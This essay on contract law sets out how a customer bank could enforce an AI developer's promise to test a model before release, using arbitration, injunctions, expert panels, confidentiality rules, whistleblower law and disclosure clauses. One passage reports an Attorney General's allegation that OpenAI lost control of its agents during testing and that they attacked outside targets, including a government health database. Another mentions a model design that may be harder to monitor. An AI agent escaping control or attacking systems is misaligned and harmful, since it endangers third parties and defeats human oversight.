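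For stronger enforcement, the bank has to ask a court to confirm the order. The judge can then punish disobedience as with any other injunction. Judges disagree about whether they can confirm an order before the arbitration ends. Patterson thought an urgent order would be worthless if they couldn't. But in Chinmax Medical Systems v. Alere (2011), a federal judge in San Diego held that the court had no jurisdiction to review an emergency arbitrator's order because it wasn't final. The bank would therefore do better to hold the arbitration in New York than in California. If both companies are incorporated in Delaware, the bank may also have to use a state court, since the Supreme Court held in Badgerow v. Walters (2022) that a federal court needs an independent basis for jurisdiction to confirm an award.

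Arbitrators also have little power over companies that did not agree to arbitrate. If a cloud company were preparing to host the developer's weights on launch day, the arbitrator could order the developer to withdraw them, but normally could not order the cloud company to delete them.

The ICC's 2026 rules allow an emergency application against a non-signatory company if the president is satisfied that an arbitration agreement binding it may exist. Mondaq's *Beyond the Terms of Reference* describes this as expanding the range of companies an applicant can target. The change could help against a subsidiary that took over the developer's contract, but not against an independent distributor whose only contract is with the developer. The bank's contract should require the developer to include the same testing and arbitration clauses in its agreements with hosts and distributors.

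### Asking a court to help

The bank can often ask a judge for a temporary order while the arbitration gets started. The Ninth Circuit held in Toyo Tire v. Continental Tire (2010) that a judge may grant such an order to keep the arbitration meaningful. California's state courts can grant one if the eventual award might otherwise be ineffectual, as it might be after an open release of model weights. The Eighth Circuit is stricter and looks for contract language that provides for such an order. Under the ICDR rules, asking a judge for temporary measures does not waive the right to arbitrate.

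English judges may be less willing to grant urgent orders when an emergency arbitrator is available. In Gerald Metals v Timis (2016), the High Court refused an urgent freezing order, reasoning that judges should act only where the arbitrators or their institution can't act effectively in time. The Arbitration Act 2025 has since made English emergency arbitrators' orders easier to enforce and confirmed that judges can make supporting orders against third parties, which could include a cloud company.

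Many contracts let the parties seek injunctions in court instead of in arbitration. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms sent disputes to arbitration but did not limit either side's right to seek equitable relief, which includes injunctions. OpenAI's consumer terms from the same year had a narrower exception for orders to stop abuse of its services or infringement of intellectual property, which are orders OpenAI is likely to want. A customer trying to stop an unsafe release would have difficulty fitting its claim into either category.

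A badly worded exception can cause years of litigation. Archer and White, a dental equipment distributor, sued its competitor Henry Schein and others in 2012 for damages and an injunction. The relevant contract sent disputes to arbitration "except for actions seeking injunctive relief." The parties fought over whether a judge or an arbitrator should decide what the exception meant, and the case went to the Supreme Court twice. The second time, in January 2021, the Court dismissed the case without resolving that question.

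Even a weak argument for arbitration can delay a case. If a federal judge refuses to send a dispute to arbitration, the developer can appeal immediately, and under Coinbase v. Bielski (2023) the judge must pause the case until the appeal is decided. Courts have not settled whether the judge can still issue a temporary order during that pause. The bank should make the exception as clear as possible, so that the developer has no plausible grounds for appeal.

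### Delaware's Rapid Arbitration Act

The *Delaware Rapid Arbitration Act* has offered a faster kind of full arbitration since 2015. The arbitrator must give a final award within 120 days of accepting the appointment, unless the contract sets another period. The parties can extend the deadline by up to 60 days if they all agree in writing. An arbitrator who misses the deadline loses a quarter of the fee, rising to three quarters after 30 days and all of it after 60, unless a judge finds exceptional circumstances.

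The parties must sign an agreement that names the Act and chooses Delaware law. At least one must be a business formed or based in the state, as many large American AI developers are, and none can be a consumer. The arbitrator need not be a lawyer, so the parties could name an expert in AI evaluation, who could hire a lawyer to rule on legal questions.

An award issued at 120 days would come long after the bank's evaluation should have finished. But the contract can set its own period, so the parties could name an arbitrator in advance and require a decision within ten days. If they also waived any appeal, the award would count as confirmed five business days after the arbitrator issued it.

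The Act is weaker on temporary orders. The Court of Chancery can grant an injunction only before the arbitrator accepts the appointment. After that, the arbitrator can make interim orders, but the Act does not list enforcing them among the court's powers. A bank worried about open weights would therefore need to get its injunction before the arbitrator accepts.

### Leaving a technical question to an expert

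A dispute over a halt clause may depend on a single question, such as whether a model scored above the threshold. The parties can leave that question to an expert, whose answer binds them. This process is narrower than arbitration. The expert normally cannot forbid a release, and courts in Delaware and England cannot confirm the expert's answer as an arbitration award. If the developer ignored the answer, the bank would have to bring a claim for breach of contract, with the answer as its main evidence.

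In Nikko Hotels v MEPC (1991), an English judge explained that an expert's decision binds the parties even if it is mistaken, unless the expert answered the wrong question.

The Delaware Supreme Court made a similar distinction in Chicago Bridge & Iron v. Westinghouse (2017). Westinghouse had bought a nuclear construction business with no initial payment, then claimed more than $2bn from the seller, mostly on the grounds that the business's past accounts were wrong. It wanted an independent auditor to decide the claim. The court held that the auditor had a much narrower role, mainly to check changes in the accounts between signing and closing.

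An expert asked to decide whether a model scored above 70 on a named test could not also decide whether the test was any good. The contract should therefore specify the version of the test, the tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets, and whether its safeguards are on. An expert could not have settled the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex just by testing the model, because OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what the framework required.

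The best-known AI contract with such a process concerned money rather than safety. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel confirmed the declaration or through 2030, whichever came first. The companies reaffirmed the process in a February 2026 statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Willison treats their amended agreement of April 2026 as the end of the AGI clause, and the panel apparently never had to rule.

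Under that agreement, the process began only when OpenAI declared AGI. A halt clause should instead let the bank call in the expert, because a developer that wants to release a model has no reason to announce that it has crossed the threshold. The developer should have to hold the release until the expert answers.

### Two clauses for the bank

Suppose the bank's lawyers copied this clause from an old contract:

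> The parties will negotiate any dispute in good faith for 45 days. If they do not settle it, three arbitrators will decide it.

If the developer gave 14 days' notice of the release and the bank complained the day it received notice, the negotiations would end 31 days after the release. The clause also names no arbitral institution that could appoint an emergency arbitrator. The bank could still ask a judge for a temporary order, but the developer would reply that the bank had promised to negotiate first.

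A better clause might read:

> Any dispute will go to ICC arbitration in New York. An emergency arbitrator may forbid a release until the final award, and a court may enforce that order immediately. Either party may at any time ask the Delaware Court of Chancery for a temporary order under the testing or notice clause. If the parties disagree about whether a model exceeds the threshold in Schedule 3, the Expert will decide within five days of either party's request. The developer will not release the model before the Expert decides.

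With this clause, the bank could apply to the ICC nine days before the planned release and ask for a first order without notice. The ICC would normally appoint an arbitrator within two days. The arbitrator's main order might not come until eight days after the planned release date, but the first order could delay the release until then. If the main order also favored the bank, it could last long enough for the evaluator to finish.

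If the parties instead disagreed about the threshold, and the bank asked the expert when it would otherwise have applied to the ICC, the expert would answer four days before the planned release. The developer would gain little from arguing, because the contract would already forbid the release while the expert was working.

The bank would still have to choose between the arbitrator and the judge. For a hosted model, the arbitrator may be enough, since a court could confirm the order a week later and make the developer switch the model off. For open weights, the bank should go to the Court of Chancery first, because a developer that defied a judge by publishing the weights could be punished for contempt, whereas defying an arbitrator would be another breach of contract.

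## What the public learns of a dispute

If the bank takes its complaint to arbitration and then settles, outsiders, who bear 99.95% of the expected loss, may never learn that the developer skipped the evaluation. If the bank sued in court instead, they probably would, because American courts keep most filings open to the public.

### From complaint to settlement

The table shows what an outsider could normally learn at each stage, assuming that the contract requires both sides to keep any arbitration confidential.

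| Stage | In court | In confidential arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| The bank demands assurance | Nothing | Nothing |
| The bank starts the case | The complaint, perhaps with some passages blacked out | Nothing |
| The bank asks for a temporary order | The motion, much of the evidence and usually the hearing | Nothing, unless the bank also asks a judge for help |
| The two sides exchange documents | Very little | Nothing |
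| Trial or final hearing | Testimony and exhibits | Nothing |
| Decision | The judge's reasons | Nothing, unless someone takes the award to court |
| Settlement | That the case is over, but rarely the terms | Nothing |

If the bank asked a judge for a temporary order nine days before the planned release, the developer's other customers could read the motion while there was still time to act. Any of them with a testing clause could sue too. If the bank went to an emergency arbitrator instead, the other customers would not know anything was wrong.

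Companies in a lawsuit exchange far more documents than they file with the court. A judge can order both sides to keep the exchanged documents confidential, and in Seattle Times v. Rhinehart (1984) the Supreme Court upheld one such order even against a newspaper. If an employee admitted in an internal email that nobody had hired the evaluator, the email would stay hidden under such an order until one side used it in a motion or at trial.

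The developer can avoid that by settling first. In federal court, the parties can end most cases without a judge's approval by filing a signed notice that leaves out the settlement terms. Florida, unusually, voids any part of a contract that conceals a "public hazard". But its statute defines a hazard as something that has already caused injury and is likely to cause more, so it would not cover an untested model that has not yet injured anyone.

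### Private hearings and the duty of secrecy

A private arbitration hearing excludes outsiders, but a party can still describe the case to a reporter afterwards unless it has a duty of confidentiality. That duty can come from the contract, the arbitration rules or the law of the place of arbitration. The main sets of arbitration rules all make hearings private, but they differ on the duty of confidentiality.

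| Rules | Do the parties have an automatic duty of confidentiality? |
|---|---|
| ICC | No, but a party can ask the tribunal to impose one |
| ICDR | No; the duty binds the arbitrators and the institution |
| SIAC | Yes, and the tribunal can penalize a party that breaks it |
| London Court of International Arbitration | Yes, with exceptions for legal duties and for enforcing or challenging an award |

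American law does not impose a general duty of confidentiality when the contract and the arbitration rules contain none. In United States v. Panhandle Eastern (1988), the government wanted documents from an ICC arbitration between a gas company's subsidiary and Algeria's state energy company. A federal judge in Delaware ordered the company to hand them over, because neither the ICC's rules nor any agreement required the parties to keep them secret. If the bank's contract sent disputes to ICC arbitration in New York without mentioning confidentiality, the bank could probably announce that the developer had skipped the evaluation, so the developer's lawyers are likely to ask for a confidentiality clause.

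English judges imply a duty of confidentiality into arbitration agreements. In Emmott v Michael Wilson & Partners (2008), the Court of Appeal listed the main exceptions: consent, a court's permission, disclosure reasonably necessary to protect a party's own legitimate interests, the interests of justice, and perhaps the public interest. A bank that wanted to warn the public about a model would be relying on the public interest exception, which is the most doubtful. Parliament left the point unsettled in the Arbitration Act 2025, after the Law Commission advised it to leave the exceptions to the judges.

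Once a dispute reaches an English court, the judge may publish a ruling even if both sides object. In 2021 Manchester City and the Premier League were in arbitration over the league's investigation of the club's finances, and both opposed publication of a court judgment in the case. The Court of Appeal allowed publication, partly because the public had a legitimate interest in how the dispute was progressing and the judgment disclosed little of substance.

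### Sealing a court file

A party that wants to keep a filed document from the public must ask the judge to seal it. Federal judges in New York then ask, in turn, whether the document is relevant to the court's decision, how strong the presumption of public access is for that kind of document, and whether the reasons for secrecy outweigh that presumption.

In California's federal courts, the test for sealing a document depends on the motion a party attaches it to. In Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler (2016), car owners who claimed that a faulty part could make their engines stall asked for a preliminary injunction requiring Chrysler to warn drivers. Both sides filed evidence under seal, and a safety group asked to see it. The Ninth Circuit held that Chrysler needed "compelling reasons" for secrecy if the motion was closely enough related to the merits of the case, as a request for a preliminary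 injunction usually is. A bank that tried to stop a release would probably face the same standard.

Rule 5.1 of Delaware's Court of Chancery requires anyone who files a confidential document to also file a public version with only the sensitive passages removed. Anyone can challenge the redactions, and the party that wants them must then show that the harm from disclosure would outweigh the public's interest in access. When Al Jazeera's American channel sued AT&T in 2013 for refusing to carry it, the court rejected many of the redactions in the complaint because they kept readers from understanding what the dispute was about.

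Under either court's approach, the developer could probably seal test results, details of the model's design and any description of how to get around its safeguards. It would struggle to seal the date it hired the evaluator, or the fact that it never hired one.

### Stafford v. IBM

When the winner of an arbitration asks a court to confirm the award, the award normally becomes part of the court's file. Elizabeth Stafford, a former IBM employee, tried to make her award public that way. IBM had dismissed her in 2018, and she had signed an agreement to take any claim to confidential arbitration. She won an age-discrimination claim on July 12, 2021.

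A week later she asked a federal court in New York to confirm the award. She filed the award under seal while asking the judge to unseal it so that her lawyer could use it for other former employees. IBM finished paying her in September. The judge still confirmed the award and ordered it unsealed, but the federal appeals court reversed both rulings in August 2023, according to Justia's *Stafford v. Int'l Bus. Machs. Corp* (2023).

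The appeals court held that Stafford had nothing left to enforce once IBM had paid, so the judge should have dismissed her request. This weakened the public's claim to see the award, because the award should have played no part in a court's decision. The court also counted the federal policy of enforcing arbitration agreements against disclosure, along with Stafford's purpose, which it described as an attempt to "launder" the documents' confidentiality through litigation.

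A developer could easily use the decision to avoid publicity. If an arbitrator awarded the bank its agreed $20m, the developer could probably keep the award secret by paying promptly. That payment, which would also settle its debt, would be less than 7% of what the developer earned by skipping the evaluation.

If an arbitrator ordered the developer to have its next model evaluated, the bank would keep an interest in enforcing that order even after a payment, so its request for confirmation would not become pointless. The appeals court distinguished earlier cases in which the two sides were still arguing about whether the loser was obeying an award. A judge could still seal parts of the award, but when Yahoo fought Microsoft's emergency award in 2013, the judge published an opinion describing the evidence and the arbitrator's reasoning.

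Iverson (2025) cautions in *Protecting the Confidentiality of an Arbitration Award in New York* that state courts may not follow *Stafford*. In its *Amicus Brief Maheu v. Twitter Inc. Second Circuit*, the US Chamber of Commerce argued that federal courts should go further and seal a whole confidential award whenever nobody contests its confirmation. A developer could then keep an award secret just by not opposing its confirmation.

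### Delaware's attempt at secret arbitration by judges

In 2009 Delaware allowed judges of the Court of Chancery to act as arbitrators in large business disputes. According to Justia's *Delaware Coal. for Open Gov't v. Strine* (2013), the parties paid $12,000 to file and $6,000 for each day after the first, and the arbitration began about 90 days after filing. The court left the cases off its public docket and admitted only the parties and their representatives to the hearings.

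A group that campaigns for open government sued the judges, including Leo Strine, who then headed the court. The federal appeals court for Delaware ruled two to one for the group in October 2013. In the main opinion, Sloviter (2013) asked whether the public had traditionally been able to attend proceedings like these and whether its presence would do any good. She thought the proceedings were essentially civil trials, since a sitting judge heard them in a courthouse and issued a binding order. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, had made a similar argument in a brief, stressing that courts could enforce the judges' decisions.

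RLF's *Delaware Coalition for Open Government, Inc. v. Strine, et al* (2013) notes that all three appeals judges wrote separate opinions. Judge Jane Roth, who dissented, saw the program as ordinary arbitration, which has usually been private. She worried that businesses would take their disputes elsewhere if Delaware could not offer confidentiality.

Under the decision, a developer and a bank cannot get a secret hearing before a judge just by agreeing to one. If the bank goes to the Court of Chancery because it wants an order backed by contempt, the developer has to accept a largely public case. The decision does not affect private arbitrators, and Delaware soon passed the Rapid Arbitration Act, which relies on them.

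### What Musk's trial made public

Public trials can reveal facts that have little to do with the result. Elon Musk lost his case against OpenAI because he sued too late, but the three-week trial gave outsiders their best evidence so far about the company's Safety and Security Committee. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified about the two delays the committee had formally requested. If the case had gone to confidential arbitration, the public might still not know that the committee had ever delayed a release.

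Earlier filings in the case had also made public testimony by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, about a 52-page memo he wrote for the board in 2023 on Sam Altman's conduct. Sutskever testified in a lawyer's office, not in court, and outsiders saw the testimony only because a party filed it.

Trial lawyers ask about what they need to prove. Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's nonprofit mission, so Kolter did not have to identify the models or explain what had worried the committee. OpenAI's restructuring agreements may produce more systematic information, because they require the company to publish an annual report on its progress toward its mission. The first was due soon after late October 2026. Not For Private Gain wants it to cover when the committee used its powers, how the company told the committee about safety incidents, and what staff and money the committee has. It also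 wants OpenAI to release the board document that sets out the committee's authority. OpenAI decides how much of this to include.

### Disclosure to investors

A publicly traded company must tell investors about important lawsuits and contracts, even if a confidentiality clause covers them. Outsiders know the price and notice period of SpaceX's computing agreements with Anthropic because SpaceX's listing documents include them. OpenAI has no such duty while it remains private, but it is reportedly planning a stock market listing in 2027 or sooner, according to Not For Private Gain.

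These rules protect investors, so they cover only what investors would consider important. The Supreme Court held in Basic v. Levinson (1988) that the importance of an uncertain event depends on its probability and size. The bank's figures put the expected cost of the skipped evaluation at $100m. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could plausibly decide that investors would not care about that amount, and a $20m payment to the bank would matter even less to them.

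The contract itself might not become public either. Companies have to file their most important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but usually not ordinary agreements with customers, even large ones. If a company does file one, it can black out terms that are not important to investors and that it normally treats as confidential. Since 2019, companies have been able to do this without asking the SEC first, although SEC staff can demand the full text. The blacked-out terms could easily include a safety clause.

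### Demands from regulators

An agreement between two companies cannot stop a government from demanding documents, and confidentiality clauses normally allow disclosures that the law requires. But regulators do not always publish the information they receive.

Under California's SB 53, large developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, within 24 hours. The public cannot use records requests to obtain the reports sent to the office, but from 2027 the office must publish an annual summary that does not identify the companies. The statute lets a developer redact its published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety,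 if it explains what kind of information it removed and why.

A regulator can release far more by suing. The public learned from the California Attorney General's November complaint how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents during testing. He also alleged that the agents had attacked targets including a foreign government's database of sensitive health information. OpenAI may dispute parts of this account, but its answer will normally be public too.

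### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee may be the only person willing to reveal a skipped evaluation. In 2024, a group of current and former staff at leading AI companies argued in an open letter, reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many AI risks were not yet regulated. Breaking a private contract is generally not illegal either, so an employee who reports a breached safety clause may also lack protection.

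SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting, or using contracts to stop them from reporting, a violation of the statute or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who sues over retaliation needs to show only that the report contributed to the developer's action. The developer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway.

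An engineer at the bank's developer would have to be careful, however:

- The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. A salesperson who saw the missing report would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected illegality.
- The engineer can safely report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The bank, the evaluator and the press are not on the list.
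- The danger has to be specific and substantial. The developer would argue that a 1-in-1,000 chance is neither.

Federal law protects narrower kinds of report. An SEC rule bars anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC. This would help if the developer had misled investors about its testing. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law.

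The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further by protecting employees and contractors who report a developer's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if the developer had broken no law. Congress does not appear to have passed it.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

What staff may tell outsiders became the subject of a public dispute in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in independently, and Korbak was its technical contact. METR published a detailed report in late August.

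OpenAI first explained the dismissals on October 1, saying its investigation had found that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). On October 9 it called their conduct a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

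The researchers' account is in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which they published on October 8. They denied leaking information to the press about a new model design that might be harder to monitor. Each also answered a separate point:

- Korbak said he had tried to follow OpenAI's policies while the company was still writing them during the investigation. He said separately that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
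- Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. He said that senior people knew about this work, and that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said that she had asked the IT department to remove it, that the department failed to do so, and that she reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes.

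*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct and a number of violations. OpenAI did not connect these with METR or the Hugging Face investigation, and it did not publish its specific reasons for the dismissals. It may have privacy or legal reasons for saying little, but outsiders cannot decide who is right from a detailed account by the people it dismissed and a general denial from the company.

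The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or restrict its work with METR. OpenAI did not end the work, and in November it agreed to host staff from METR and three other organizations as "embedded assessors", as described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Whether it restricted the work is more debatable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the program fell far short of Altman's promise to give outside evaluators access like an employee's.

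Korbak and colleagues also asked OpenAI to set clear rules for how employees may work with outside safety groups. The bank has an interest in such rules because its testing clause depends on the developer's staff answering the evaluator's questions. Staff who are unsure what they may reveal are likely to say too little. The contract could name the people who may talk to the evaluator, list what they may share, and forbid the developer to punish them for sharing it.

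### Publishing the outcome without the details

Developers have good reasons to keep some details of a safety dispute confidential. A rival could copy a training method described in an evaluator's report, and an attacker could exploit a disclosed weakness before the developer fixed it. Staff may also write more frankly about a model's problems if they do not expect their words to become public. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it.

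None of these reasons for secrecy applies to the mere fact that a developer released a model without a promised evaluation. The argument about frankness is also weaker than it seems, because the same secrecy protects staff who saw a danger and ignored it.

Recent agreements with evaluators treat the details of a model separately from the circumstances of its evaluation. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo are to spend four months inside OpenAI, which has agreed that they can publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. If OpenAI withheld a model or cut the work short, Apollo could presumably tell the public without describing the model. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, written before its own six-week project, set out what the group expected to publish and the conditions its staff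 would work under.

The bank could add a similar clause to its contract:

> Within five days of any order, award or settlement concerning the testing or notice clause, the developer will publish a statement that identifies the model and the promise in dispute, and reports any finding of breach, any payment or order, and whether the developer has complied. The statement will not include test results, model design or security weaknesses. If the developer does not publish it, the bank or the Monitor may. Nothing in this contract prevents anyone from reporting a safety concern to a public authority.

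The clause has to cover settlements, because otherwise the developer could pay the bank to keep quiet just before an arbitrator ruled. It should also give the Monitor, the nonprofit that can enforce the testing clause, its own right to publish, since the bank might accept money to waive the statement. Even if a settlement included no finding of breach, the public would still learn that someone had complained about a named model and that the developer had paid.

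A notice published five days after an award comes too late to prevent a release, so the parties could also require an earlier one. The developer would publish one sentence on the day it releases a model, stating whether the evaluator had delivered its report. This would reveal no trade secret, and every customer and regulator could learn what only the bank would otherwise know. If the statement were false, California's Attorney General could use it as evidence of deception, even if the bank never went to court.
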